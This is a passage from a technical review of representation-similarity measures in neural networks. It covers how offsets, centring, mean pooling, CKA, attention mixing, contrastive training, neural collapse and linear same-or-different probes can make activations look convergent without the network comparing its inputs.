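With K = 100, the similarity is 0.9997 with three remaining tokens and still 0.99 with 100. Cárdenas Piepereit connects the effect to two earlier findings about language models. A few activations at fixed positions are enormous, and initial tokens called "attention sinks" receive a lot of attention regardless of their content. The network depends on the first token even though it carries little information about the text. In a later experiment, replacing the state at the first position disrupted attention for the rest of the generated text.

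Leaving the first position out of the average removed the extreme values but not all of the offset. At layer 8 of Phi-3-mini, synonyms had an average cosine of 0.689, below the baseline of 0.805 from randomly formed pairs, so the 0.689 is not evidence that the model represents their shared meaning.

### Subtracting the average state

The usual remedy is centring. The researcher averages the model's states at each layer over a large reference set of inputs, then subtracts this average from every state before computing cosines. In the offset model, the average is close to m because the individual parts cancel, and the centred cosine of a pair is s. Diera and colleagues subtracted the average over all the programs when comparing programming languages, and the average over programs and English problem descriptions together when comparing code with English.

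Centring two activations u and v on their own average makes their cosine −1 whenever u and v differ at all, whether or not the inputs match. The average is (u + v)/2, and subtracting it leaves (u − v)/2 and −(u − v)/2, which point in opposite directions. Small reference sets have a milder version of the same problem. The centred states of N inputs add up to zero, so if they have equal lengths, their average pairwise cosine must be −1/(N − 1), which is −0.11 for ten inputs and −0.001 for a thousand.

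The composition of the reference set matters too. Suppose that all the a inputs are English and all the b inputs are French, and that each language has its own offset: m + d for English and m − d for French. Centring on the combined set removes m but leaves d and −d, which point in opposite directions. With q = |d|²/|e|², and d at right angles to the individual parts, a translation pair has the centred cosine

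(s − q) / (1 + q)

If s is 0.8 and q is 1, the result is −0.1. Centring each language on its own average would give 0.8. Both numbers correctly describe the same states, but only the second isolates what the two sentences share beyond their languages.

Even after centring, a few directions may carry most of the variation. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) distinguishes average cosine from the spread of variance across dimensions, which it measures with IsoScore. Holmström and colleagues report that OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B both have a random-pair cosine of 0.99. But at the layer where the languages share most, 98 per cent of the variance is spread over 3,477 directions in OPT and only two in Qwen3. Centring works well for states like OPT's. In Qwen3, two centred states can have a cosine near 1 or −1 just because of where they lie along those two directions. When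 Holmström and colleagues removed the two directions, they found that most of the information about a text's language was in the remaining ones, which have little effect on an ordinary cosine.

### Averaging over more tokens

Tamo and colleagues averaged each text's token states because the same content takes different numbers of tokens in different languages, which makes token-by-token comparison difficult. They describe the averaged score as robust to such differences, but the number of tokens still affects it in another way.

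Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, derived the effect for a simple model in which each token's state is the common vector m plus independent noise. The noise has variance σ² in each of d coordinates, so its squared length is about σ²d. Averaging n tokens leaves m as it is and divides the squared length of the noise by n. For two unrelated texts, the dot product of the averages is still about |m|², and if the texts have n₁ and n₂ tokens,

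cos ≈ 1 / √[(1 + σ²d / (n₁|m|²)) (1 + σ²d / (n₂|m|²))]

This is the offset formula again. If r is the ratio |m|²/(σ²d) for a single token, averaging n tokens turns it into nr, and two texts of equal length have a cosine of nr/(1 + nr). For their synthetic test, Mitra and Kumar set d = 4,096, |m| = 10 and σ = 1, which makes r about 0.024:

| Tokens in each text | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
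| Cosine of unrelated texts | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.96 |

A text has the same number of tokens at every layer, so length alone cannot make a similarity curve rise with depth. But in a long text, a small increase in the offset can greatly raise the similarity between averages. If r grows from 0.01 at one layer to 0.05 at a later one, the cosine between single tokens rises from 0.01 to 0.05, while the cosine between averages of 100 tokens rises from 0.5 to 0.83.

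The formula exaggerates the effect for real texts, because tokens of one text share more than m. They also share a topic, a language and a context, which averaging does not remove, so the cosine of two long, unrelated texts levels off below 1. The synthetic settings also contradict the model's premise that the common vector is much longer than the noise, since the common vector has a length of 10 and the noise has a length of 64. In a model where two single tokens have a cosine of 0.5, the formula gives 0.91 for 10 tokens and 0.99 for 100, so length can raise the cosine much less.

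Even a small effect can dominate a comparison of cosines that are all close to 1. Mitra and Kumar found signs of this in trained models. They took solutions to 164 programming problems in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go, and computed how much closer each language was to Python than to the other languages. In four code models, the ratio of the shortest to the longest solution, counted in tokens, explained 52 to 75 per cent of the variance in this "Python proximity". The depth of the programs' syntax trees and the share of tokens the programs had in common explained almost no additional variance. For translated sentences in Mistral-7B, the length ratio explained 23 per cent of the variance in cosine between English and French, and 33 per cent between English and German.

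These regressions do not isolate the averaging effect, because a loose translation may differ from the original in both length and meaning, and both differences would lower the cosine. Mitra and Kumar also say that Python's short programs inflate its similarity to other languages. But under their formula, shorter texts have lower cosines, so Python's brevity should make it look more distant. In their regression, Python proximity increases as the solutions become more equal in length, which agrees with the formula.

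They are similarly wrong to expect the length effect to shrink steadily as a model becomes less anisotropic, an expectation based on their measure of anisotropy, σ²d/|m|², which falls as the common vector grows. The effect is greatest at intermediate anisotropy. The change from 10 to 100 tokens is largest when r is about 0.03, very near the value in their synthetic test, and it disappears when the common vector is either absent or dominant.

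Diera and colleagues found the same kind of dependence in other data. Their programs averaged about 280 characters in Python and 1,700 in Rust. In Qwen2.5-Coder, the ranking of eleven programming languages by similarity to English descriptions closely followed their ranking by program length at some layers, with an absolute rank correlation of up to 0.96. In StarEncoder, the correlation never exceeded 0.23. To control for this, they centred the states and kept only programs of 200 to 800 characters, which reduced the longest language average to 1.61 times the shortest. With these controls, no programming language was central to all the others, but scripting languages such as Python and Ruby were still closest to English, so length explained only part of the original pattern.

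### Whether convergence survives another measure

Mitra and Kumar chose a different remedy. They replaced the cosine with linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure that Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing networks. The researcher arranges the states in two matrices, X and Y, so that each row of X has a partner in Y, and subtracts the average of each column. Then

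CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1 and is high when rows that resemble each other in X have partners that resemble each other in Y. Mitra and Kumar used tokens that appeared in both texts as the partners.

With CKA, the length ratio explained less than 1 per cent of the variance for the translated sentences. In CodeLlama-7B, the regression explained 13 per cent of the variance in Python proximity, down from 72 per cent, and the length coefficient went from 0.86 to −0.37. CKA remained high in several models. It was 0.9997 for English with French or German in Mistral-7B. For Python with the other languages, it was 0.997 in CodeLlama-13B and 0.91 in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, but 0.65 and 0.52 in the two smaller CodeLlama models. Mitra and Kumar conclude that the convergence is real and that only the special position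 of Python or English was an artefact.

Mitra and Kumar's case for CKA has errors, though. They say that CKA is unaffected by any invertible linear transformation of the states, and that adding a common vector is such a transformation. Kornblith and colleagues show that linear CKA is unaffected by rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling, but not by every invertible linear map. They deliberately rejected the broader property because a measure that has it gives the same score to any two sets of full-rank states with at least as many coordinates as examples. Adding a common vector is not a linear map, and it leaves CKA unchanged only because the researcher first subtracts the column averages. Yet elsewhere in their paper, Mitra and Kumar say that such shifts do affect CKA. They also report different results for CKA and the RV coefficient, an older statistic, although Kornblith and colleagues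 note that linear CKA is equivalent to it. At least one of the two calculations must therefore depart from the standard definition.

The high scores are weak evidence of convergence. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) shows that ordinary CKA is inflated when the states have many more coordinates than there are rows. For two independent sets of k rows of random numbers with d coordinates, the score is about d/(d + k). Mitra and Kumar required only three shared tokens per sentence pair, and unrelated random states with three rows and 4,096 coordinates score 0.999. The score is lower with more rows or when variance is concentrated in a few directions, so the right baseline can only come from unrelated sentences in the same model. The shared tokens are also written the same way in both languages, so their states are likely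 to be similar from the start.

CKA also did poorly as a measure of what languages share. Holmström and colleagues trained their 21 models on tasks in English, tested them in other languages, and found no association between CKA and how well the training transferred. A measure of how often a token's five nearest neighbours include tokens from other languages had a rank correlation of 0.90 with transfer. This better supports the view that trained models bring languages together in a useful way, though it still concerns texts that the models process one at a time.

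### Mixing by attention

In separate runs, an offset or averaging over tokens can raise the similarity of two inputs without any exchange between them. When the network reads both inputs in one sequence, attention adds an exchange, and the simplest kind of exchange also makes states more similar. Let u and v be the states of a and b, at a right angle and of length 1. Each takes a share α of the other:

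u' = (1 − α)u + αv, and v' = αu + (1 − α)v

Their dot product is 2α(1 − α), and each has squared length (1 − α)² + α², so

cos = 2α(1 − α) / [(1 − α)² + α²]

With α = 0.1 the cosine rises from 0 to 0.22, and with α = 0.3 it rises to 0.72. Repeating the step with α = 0.1 raises it to 0.81 after five layers and 0.98 after ten. In a left-to-right model, only the later input can take in the earlier one, so a single step raises the cosine to 0.11 with α = 0.1 and 0.39 with α = 0.3.

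This exchange involves no comparison, because the share α is fixed and the network mixes matched and unmatched inputs in the same way. Each new state is the sum of a part that depends only on a and a part that depends only on b, so its mixed difference is zero. The mixing also narrows the gap between matched and unmatched pairs. With α = 0.1, a pair that starts at a similarity of 0.5 moves to 0.65, while one that starts at 0 moves to 0.22.

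In a trained transformer, attention weights depend on the content of the tokens. A token from input a may attend more strongly to a token from input b when the two match. Matched pairs would then mix more, and their similarity would rise faster. The attention score would depend on both inputs and on the relation between them, which are the first two conditions for a comparison. We cannot tell from a rise in similarity whether the weights behave this way, because constant weights also produce one.

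The mathematics of mixing in untrained transformers is well developed. When attention spreads evenly, every token receives the same average of the whole sequence, and without residual connections all the tokens end up pointing in one direction. Researchers call this rank collapse. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* gives exact results for very wide layers and very long sequences. Below a critical scale of the random weights that set the attention scores, one attention layer raises the average cosine between tokens to 1. A residual connection slows the process. If it is as strong as the attention output, and ρ is the average cosine between tokens, the paper's equations reduce to

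ρ → 2ρ / (1 + ρ)

for the attention step. A starting value of 0.10 becomes 0.18, 0.31, 0.47, 0.64 and 0.78 over five steps. The quantity ρ/(1 − ρ), which corresponds to r in the offset model, doubles each time. Even attention thus builds up a common vector within the sequence, at the expense of what distinguishes the tokens.

One might expect this to depend on the same weights acting again and again. Koubbi, Geshkovski and Rigollet (2026), in *Homogenized Transformers*, analysed attention layers with fresh random weights in every layer and still found clustering. When attention is nearly even and the states have many dimensions, the average similarity u follows the logistic equation

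du/dt = u(1 − u)

where t is a rescaled depth. Here u/(1 − u) grows exponentially, the continuous counterpart of the doubling above. The random weights push in a different direction at each layer, but they push all the tokens of the sequence together. When attention is sharp and each token attends to only a few others, the tokens receive different pushes, and their similarity changes very slowly.

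These theorems describe networks before training, and developers choose initial weights and residual connections that prevent full collapse. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* reports that 60-layer models fail to train if they start in the collapsed regime. In left-to-right models, only the later tokens collapse, because the early ones have little text to average over.

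Trained models show a weaker version of the pattern. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the cosine between tokens of the same prompt increases with depth in Llama. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* contrasts this with the cosine between different prompts, which stays level, and suggests that the increase occurs because tokens of the same prompt update together and draw on the same context.

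*OrthoRank* (2025) reports results that don't fully fit that explanation. In five Llama models, tokens throughout a sequence became more similar to the first token with depth, but their similarity to the token at position 50 showed no consistent trend. General mixing should have made them more similar to both. A growing component along the first token's direction fits the results better. This component would have only a small effect on the similarity between other tokens. For example, two tokens that each have a cosine of 0.3 with the first token, and nothing else in common, have a cosine of 0.09 with each other. Some of the convergence within a prompt may therefore be another case of a common offset.

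The activations for two unrelated texts can become more similar simply because the texts share a prompt. Running the texts separately removes this effect, so the baseline for a joint run has to include unrelated texts that the model also reads together.

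## How training for a later readout draws states together

Shared weights, offsets and averaging make activations more similar for both matched and unmatched pairs of inputs, and they usually narrow the gap in similarity between the two kinds of pair. Training can widen that gap, because a network that processes each input separately can learn to give similar states to inputs that a later component should treat alike. The gap then grows with depth, even though no layer has access to both inputs.

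### The contrastive loss of a twin encoder

Developers of twin encoders, which run each input separately through the same weights, train for this separation directly. Fonseca and Guidetti (2022), in *Similarity and Generalization*, trained small twin encoders to judge whether two pictures belong to the same class. If z(a) and z(b) are the final vectors for the two pictures, the output layer computes their distance

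d = |z(a) − z(b)|

and the contrastive loss for the pair is

L = y d² + (1 − y) [max(0, m − d)]²

The label y is 1 for a matching pair and 0 for a non-matching pair. The margin m is a constant, which Fonseca and Guidetti set to 1. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average L over all training pairs.

For a matching pair, only the term d² remains, and it is zero only when the two vectors coincide. Its gradient with respect to z(a) is 2[z(a) − z(b)], so training moves the vectors towards each other, and the gradient is larger when they are further apart.

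For a pair labeled "different", the loss is (m − d)² as long as d is smaller than m. This term pushes the vectors apart with a force proportional to the missing distance, m − d. Once d reaches the margin m, the loss and its gradient are zero, so the pair no longer affects training. With m = 1, the loss at d = 0.5 is 0.25 for either label. The trained network uses this halfway point, m/2, as its threshold and classifies a pair as "same" if d is below it.

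The training procedure does compare the two pictures, because the loss depends on both vectors and on the label. But it leaves behind only a fixed set of weights, and the mixed difference of every hidden state is still zero. For two inputs s and t, the mixed difference of the squared distance is

D = 0 − d² − d² + 0 = −2d²

where d is the distance between z(s) and z(t). By pushing different inputs apart, training strengthens the interaction in the readout and creates none in the states.

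Fonseca and Guidetti also replaced some of the pair labels with random ones. Such labels can contradict each other, for example by marking a and b as matching, b and c as matching, and a and c as different. A loss of zero would require all three vectors to coincide and two of them to be a margin apart. When many pairs had pictures in common, even large networks could not learn all the training labels. With a fraction P of wrong labels and C classes, the training error levelled off at about

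P(1 − P) / [2(C − 1)]

which is 0.5 per cent for 10 per cent wrong labels and ten classes. A network that reads both pictures together could in principle memorise a separate answer for each pair. A twin encoder has to give each picture a single position, whatever its partner.

### Classifiers draw classes together without seeing pairs

An ordinary image classifier trains on single pictures with class labels, yet it also brings members of a class together. Researchers call the end state of this process neural collapse. *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) lists four properties that the last layer approaches late in training:

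- The states of each class shrink towards their average.
- After centring, the class averages have equal lengths and equal angles between them.
- The classifier's weight vectors line up with these averages.
- The network chooses the class whose average is nearest.

In the limit, two centred states have a cosine of 1 if they belong to the same class and −1/(C − 1) if they don't, where C is the number of classes.

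Training draws together the states of pictures in the same class because the last layer uses one weight matrix W to compute the class scores Wh from every picture's state h. If training requires the same scores for every picture in a class, then Wh(a) must equal Wh(b) for any two pictures a and b in that class. Their states can still differ in the part that does not affect the scores, but a penalty on long states, which many theoretical models include, removes that part.

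Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026), in *Topological Neural Collapse*, measured how states converge at each layer of classifiers with six hidden layers. They divided the spread of states within classes by the spread between classes. In the last hidden layer, training lowered this ratio from 1.25 to 0.004 for handwritten digits (MNIST), from 21.3 to 0.034 for photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), and from 48.1 to 0.0013 for photographs in a hundred classes (CIFAR-100). Once training began, the ratio was lower in deeper layers, and it kept falling at every layer as training continued. These measurements use only the training pictures, which the networks had processed 300 times, so states may converge less for new pictures.

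In the same networks, correlations between units became much less stable within a class. This need not contradict the collapse, because correlations describe the pattern in whatever little variation is left, regardless of its size.

*A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* derives the layer-by-layer decrease for networks without activation functions and finds that it depends on the ratio of depth to width. Such a network computes only weighted sums, so it could not produce a nonzero mixed difference even if it received both inputs at once. With random weights, it would show little convergence. Training alone can therefore draw classes together in a network that cannot compare inputs.

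### Prompts that call for the same next token

A language model is also a classifier, with the next token as the class. It multiplies the final state h by a vector w for each token in its vocabulary and turns the resulting scores into probabilities p. If the correct next token is c, the loss is −log p(c), and training pushes h in the direction

w(c) − Σ p(v) w(v)

where the sum runs over all tokens v. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) shows that this is itself a contrastive loss, which draws the state towards the vector of the correct token and away from the others. Two prompts with the same next token are thus drawn towards the same vector, although the training procedure never pairs them.

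Most prompts have several possible continuations. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, describe them with a table S that has a row for each word and a column for each context. An entry is 1 if the word follows the context somewhere in the training data and 0 otherwise. Subtracting each column's average gives a centred table S̃. Their theory assumes that training can place the state of each context anywhere, that states have at least as many coordinates as there are words, and that the penalty on large weights and states is vanishingly small. It also uses S̃ as an approximation, which is exact only in symmetric cases. From their result it follows that, up to scale, the dot products between the states are the entries of

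(S̃ᵀS̃)^½

so contexts with the same possible next words have identical states.

In a vocabulary of only apple, tulip, dog and shark, two contexts that can both continue with apple or tulip have states with a cosine of 1. The state for a context that allows only dog or shark has a cosine of −1 with those states, and the state for one that allows apple or dog has a cosine of 0. The theory contains no layers and does not use the wording of the contexts, so the grouping comes entirely from the words that follow. In a small experiment with sentences about organisms, Zhao and Thrampoulidis found that contexts describing plants and those describing animals formed separate clusters.

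Real models violate the assumption about coordinates, because their vocabularies have many more tokens than their states have coordinates. Still, *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) found in hundreds of language models that neural collapse strengthens with model size and more training. *Collapsed Language Models Promote Fairness* (2024) defines the class average in such studies as the average state of all contexts with a given next token. The collapse remains partial because some tokens are far more common than others and developers stop training long before the error vanishes.

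This mechanism should matter most near the output, and some evidence shows a change there. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (2026) measured how many of a token's nearest neighbours are occurrences of the same word. The fraction is close to 1 in the early and middle layers but drops to 0.2–0.4 in the last layers for the most varied texts. Late states therefore depend less on the current word. The study did not test whether the new neighbours share a next token.

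Shao and colleagues' curves fit the shared-output explanation better, because near the output different questions in one language converged while translations of the same question moved apart. They measured the last token's state, from which the model predicts the first token of its answer. The answers to two unrelated English questions can begin with the same word, but the answers to an English question and its Chinese translation usually cannot. If late convergence were a sign of matching content, the translations should have converged and the different questions should have moved apart.

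Unrelated prompts need not converge in the late layers if their continuations differ. The cosine similarities in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* stay level across the measured layers, which is compatible with this, but the measurements leave out the last layer, where a shared output should have the greatest effect. *TokDrift* (2025) compared program code before and after changes to spacing or naming style. The similarity between the two versions rose from almost 0 at the input to a plateau in the middle layers, then fell at the last layer, even though the code's meaning was unchanged. Some of the changes may have altered the next token, which would explain the fall.

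### English, Chinese and reordered inputs

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Under the Shadow of Babel*, interpret late convergence as evidence of shared meaning. They wrote 400 causal chains in English and Chinese, such as "Once toaster heats, bread toasts, then aroma spreads", and a reversed version of each, which in this example starts with the aroma and ends with the toaster. A question about the final result followed each chain. Their main model, Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, answered 91.0 per cent of the English questions and 91.2 per cent of the Chinese ones correctly. With reversed chains, it answered 88.5 per cent correctly in English and 76.5 per cent in Chinese.

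Wang and colleagues ran every version separately and took the state at the last token of the chain, so averaging over texts of different lengths does not affect the results. They computed the cosine between versions at each layer, using only chains that the model answered correctly in both versions. English and Chinese were the most similar pair in most layers. Chinese and reversed Chinese were the least similar in the middle layers. In the final layers, all the cosines were relatively high, and the researchers infer that a model that solves the task forms "functionally equivalent causal representations". They do not claim that the model compares the versions.

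A shared output could produce the same late rise. The last token of the chain comes before the question, so its state contains nothing about the question. That state helps predict the end of the sentence or the "therefore" that opens each question, rather than the answer. Every chain continues this way, whatever its subject. This explanation is strongest for a chain and its reversal in the same language. Between English and Chinese, the next tokens differ but play the same role.

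The two explanations predict different results for chains about unrelated events. If convergence reflects equivalent causal content, a chain about a toaster and one about a bus should stay further apart than two versions of the same chain. If it reflects a shared continuation, the unrelated chains should converge too. Wang and colleagues report no pairs of unrelated chains. Shao and colleagues found that unrelated questions converged late, which favours the second explanation. Without a baseline, a "relatively high" cosine is also hard to interpret, since cosines between unrelated questions exceed 0.90 in several Qwen models.

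Analyzing only correctly answered chains can't show whether convergence is related to success, because the states might converge just as much when the model fails. Functional equivalence is a claim about effects, so testing it would require swapping the states between versions and checking whether the answers stay the same. Even if they do, the last token's state might matter little, because the model can attend to the whole chain when it reads the question.

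The similarity in the middle layers is harder to explain by a shared output. Chinese and reversed Chinese share a language, a continuation and nearly all their words, yet they were less similar than English and Chinese. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the order of the causal chain. The last words may be a simpler explanation. Both forward versions end with the aroma spreading, while the reversed versions end with the toaster heating, so of the two pairs, only English and Chinese end with the same meaning. Comparing different chains that end in the same event would show how much of the similarity comes from those last words.

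### Cross-encoder states as search vectors

Unlike a twin encoder, a cross-encoder can compare its two inputs internally. In *Can Cross Encoders Produce Useful Sentence Embeddings?* (2025), Ananthakrishnan, Dolby and colleagues tested whether a cross-encoder's hidden states could also serve as search vectors. The model expects two sentences, so they paired each query and each document with a copy of itself, which meant that no query appeared in the same sequence as a document. They then averaged the token states at every layer.

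Their main score, Hits@10, is the share of queries for which a correct document appears among the ten most similar. They tested the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors before any attention, on ten datasets. For one cross-encoder, this layer reached at least 80 per cent of a comparable twin encoder's final-layer score on five datasets, but less than 30 per cent on two. For a second, larger pair of models, it reached at least 79 per cent on five datasets and less than 30 per cent on one. The twin encoders' own embedding layers scored about 29 per cent lower than the cross-encoders'. Averaging the states of this layer is essentially averaging word vectors, so the scores mainly measure how well a search can do with the words alone.

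In the first pair of models, the twin encoder's score improved from layer to layer, although that network cannot compare its inputs. The cross-encoder, which can compare them, had a declining score and did poorly in its later layers. Someone who took a rising score as a sign of comparison would therefore have picked the wrong network.

The cross-encoder's training requires only one score per pair, so its later layers could lose the details that distinguish one sentence from thousands of others. That alone could explain why these layers make poor search vectors. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues suggest a different reason, that the layers compute differences between the two sentences. This is also possible, because each sentence is paired with itself, so every pair is a perfect match, and a layer that computed only the match would give nearly the same result for all sentences.

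The early layers of a cross-encoder seem to hold useful encodings of single sentences. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues copied a cross-encoder's embedding layer and first attention layer into a two-layer twin encoder, which they then trained for search. Its Hits@10 averaged 0.62 over twelve datasets, against 0.57 for a two-layer model started from random weights and 0.67 for the full twelve-layer twin encoder.

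### States that stay apart while the ranking works

A readout can also work well when matching states are far apart. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, has one encoder for images and another for text, each with its own weights. It trains on batches of images with their captions. If x is the vector of an image and y₁ to yₙ are the vectors of all the captions in the batch, all scaled to length 1, the loss for an image with caption i is

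−log [exp(x·yᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(x·yⱼ/τ)]

where the sum runs over all the captions j. A second term does the same for each caption over all the images. The constant τ, called the temperature, is 0.01 in the finished model.

Only the differences between the cosines affect this loss. If the correct caption has a cosine of 0.30 and a wrong one 0.20, the correct caption gets exp(10), or about 22,000, times the weight of the wrong one. Cosines of 0.90 and 0.80 would give the same ratio. Adding a vector g to every caption's vector, without rescaling, adds the same number x·g to all the scores for an image with vector x and leaves their ranking unchanged. The loss of Fonseca and Guidetti, by contrast, is zero for a matching pair only if the two vectors coincide.

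Liang and colleagues found that CLIP's images and captions occupy separate regions, which they call the modality gap. For 5,000 matching pairs, the average image vector and the average caption vector were 0.82 apart. The average squared distance between partners cannot be smaller than the squared distance between the two averages, so the average cosine of the matching pairs was at most

1 − 0.82²/2 = 0.66

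CLIP can classify a picture by choosing the class description whose vector is most similar to the picture's. One version classified 90.1 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly with the original gap between its picture and text vectors. When Liang and colleagues shifted the two groups of vectors to find the best gap, accuracy rose only to 90.8 per cent, and the best gap was larger than the original.

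The gap arises partly because the two encoders start with separate random weights, and training can preserve or even create it. In one model that Liang and colleagues trained, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30. By the same calculation, its matching pairs had an average cosine of at most 0.16 after training. For another model, they rotated the caption vectors so that the initial gap was only 0.04, and training widened it to 0.75.

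This result depends heavily on the temperature. At τ = 0.01, moving CLIP's images and captions closer together increased the loss. Fine-tuning at 0.1 or 1 greatly reduced the gap or closed it. In a simulation with six pairs, a gap lowered the loss at low temperature only when some images were closer to the wrong caption than to their own. Liang and colleagues therefore suspect that hard or mislabelled pairs help keep images and captions apart.

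## How a same-or-different probe can do the comparing itself

A probe that classifies pairs as "same" or "different" needs information about both inputs. If the researcher ran the inputs through the network separately, the network never combined them, so the probe must do any comparing. The probe's accuracy can still rise from layer to layer, just as it would if the network had compared the inputs and the probe only read off the result. To tell these cases apart, we first need to know what the researcher feeds to the probe.

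### What the probe receives

| Probe | What it receives | Can it compare separately encoded inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed comparison | the cosine, absolute difference or coordinate-by-coordinate product of h(a) and h(b) | yes, by construction |
| Nonlinear, two states | h(a) and h(b) side by side | yes, if training finds a way |
| Linear, two states | h(a) and h(b) side by side, or h(a) − h(b) | no |
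| Linear, joint state | one state from a run on both inputs | no, the network must already have combined them |

A small change in the features can let a probe compare two inputs. *RelBERT* (2023), a study of relations between words, lists the usual options for a classifier of word pairs: the two vectors side by side or their difference, with or without the coordinate-by-coordinate product. A linear classifier can only add up evidence from each word unless the researcher multiplies the two vectors before training and includes the product as a feature.

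In the toy network that converges first and compares last, each input's state at layer 0 is either (1, 0) or (−1, 0). The absolute difference of two states is (0, 0) for "same" pairs and (2, 0) for "different" pairs. Their elementwise product is (1, 0) for "same" pairs and (−1, 0) for "different" pairs, and their cosine is 1 for "same" and −1 for "different". All three features separate the pairs perfectly at layer 0, although the network makes no comparison until layer 4.

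The accuracy of such a probe can also rise with depth. In the other toy example, the state at layer k was (k·m, w), where m is an input's meaning and w its wording. Suppose "same" means the same meaning, all combinations are equally common, and the probe applies the best threshold to the cosine. At layer 0 the cosine depends only on wording, so the probe gets 50 per cent of pairs right. At layer 1, pairs that share only meaning and pairs that share only wording all have a cosine of 0, and the probe gets 75 per cent right. From layer 2 on it gets every pair right. The rise reflects a real change in how the network encodes single inputs.

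A nonlinear probe can compute even more by itself. *Excess Separability* (2026) reviews earlier work on probes and notes that a sufficiently expressive one can recover any property that is computable from the input. If two states still identify their inputs, it is always possible to compute from them whether the inputs match. A strong enough probe, with enough training data, could therefore succeed at every layer of a twin encoder.

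### Why a linear probe on two separate states stops at 75 per cent

Because a linear probe only adds up weighted coordinates, its score on h(a) and h(b) has the form p(a) + q(b), one number for each input. Suppose the probe answers "same" when the score exceeds a threshold t. To classify all four toy pairs correctly, it would need

p(+1) + q(+1) > t and p(−1) + q(−1) > t

for the "same" pairs, and

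p(+1) + q(−1) ≤ t and p(−1) + q(+1) ≤ t

for the "different" pairs. Adding the first two conditions gives a total above 2t. Adding the last two gives a total of at most 2t for the same four numbers, which is a contradiction.

A linear probe can still get three of the four cases right. If it answers "same" only when a + b is greater than 1, it classifies (+1, +1), (+1, −1) and (−1, +1) correctly and (−1, −1) incorrectly. An accuracy of 75 per cent is therefore no evidence that the network has combined the two inputs.

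The same limit applies to any number of items, provided that every combination is equally common within its class and the two classes count equally. Any two items form four pairs, as in the toy example, and the probe can get at most three of them right. Averaging over all such sets of four gives at most 75 per cent. A simple rule reaches this limit when the "same" pairs are exact copies. The probe subtracts one coordinate of h(b) from the same coordinate of h(a) and answers "different" only if the result is negative. Every "same" pair gives 0, and every "different" pair gives a negative result in one of its two orders, so the probe gets all of the "same" pairs and half of the "different" pairs right. This rule also works for items that never appeared in training.

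AUC is harder to inflate because it depends only on how the pairs rank against each other. On the four toy pairs, every additive score has an AUC of exactly 0.5. The two "same" scores have the same sum as the two "different" scores, so if one "same" pair scores above both "different" pairs, the other must score below both. Deng's linear probe on separately encoded sentences stayed near 0.5, and it would have done so even if the separate states had held everything needed for a comparison.

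Researchers on word meaning ran into this limit when they trained classifiers to predict whether one word entails another, as "cat" entails "animal". In *Relations such as Hypernymy*, Roller and Erk (2016) wrote the score of a linear classifier on two word vectors as a sum of two terms, one for each word, and noted that it cannot estimate the relationship between the words. They also review a 2015 analysis by Levy and colleagues, who concluded that such classifiers accept "cat" and "animal" because "animal" is a typical category word. The classifiers would accept "sofa" and "animal" for the same reason. A linear classifier on the difference between the two vectors has the same defect.

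The classifiers still scored well, and Roller and Erk looked for the reason in the weights. The weights for the category word pointed towards contexts like "animals such as". So the classifier had learned a useful property of single words, which is whether people use them to introduce examples. To test whether interaction between the words would help, *Path-based vs. Distributional Information in Recognizing Lexical Semantic Relations* (2016) added a hidden layer, which also moves the comparison into the classifier.

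### What linear decoding from a joint state shows

The same proof provides a test for interaction when the network reads both inputs in one run. If a linear probe on the joint state clearly exceeds 75 per cent on a balanced set of pairs, the state cannot be additive, so the inputs must have interacted at that layer or earlier. The probe does not show whether later layers use the result. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, removed decodable quantities with little effect on the output.

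It also leaves open whether training had anything to do with the interaction. Two ReLU units are enough to compute the absolute difference of two numbers:

ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) = |a − b|

An untrained layer is unlikely to contain exactly these two units, but a linear probe can choose the weights with which it adds up the units that are there. Take the toy inputs again and a layer of m units that each compute ReLU(w₁a + w₂b), with independent random weights from the same bell curve. The mixed difference of one unit is

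|w₁ + w₂| − |w₁ − w₂|

which is zero only if one of the weights is zero. Nearly every random unit therefore contains an interaction.

With three or more units, a linear probe can almost always classify all four pairs. It fails only if the same input has the larger weight in absolute value in every unit, and that weight always has the same sign. For example, if w₂ is positive and larger than |w₁| in every unit, then every unit outputs 0 whenever b is −1, and the probe cannot separate (+1, −1) from (−1, −1). There are four such cases, each with probability (1/4)^m for m units, so the chance of failure is 1 in 16 for three units and about 1 in 260,000 for ten.

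Hidden states have thousands of coordinates instead of one, and a good probe should also work on new items. How many training items it needs for that depends on whether the features are fixed or can adapt to the task.

### Learning equality with fixed or adapted features

Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, studied this question in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. The input is two symbols side by side, each a random vector with d coordinates. Half of the training pairs are "same" pairs, and the training set uses only L different symbols. Every test pair uses new symbols.

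A setting that Tong and Pehlevan call richness controls how much the hidden units change during training. In the lazy regime, they hardly change, so the network amounts to a readout over nearly fixed random features. Training a linear probe on an untrained joint layer gives essentially the same thing. In the rich regime, the hidden units change substantially and become specific to the task.

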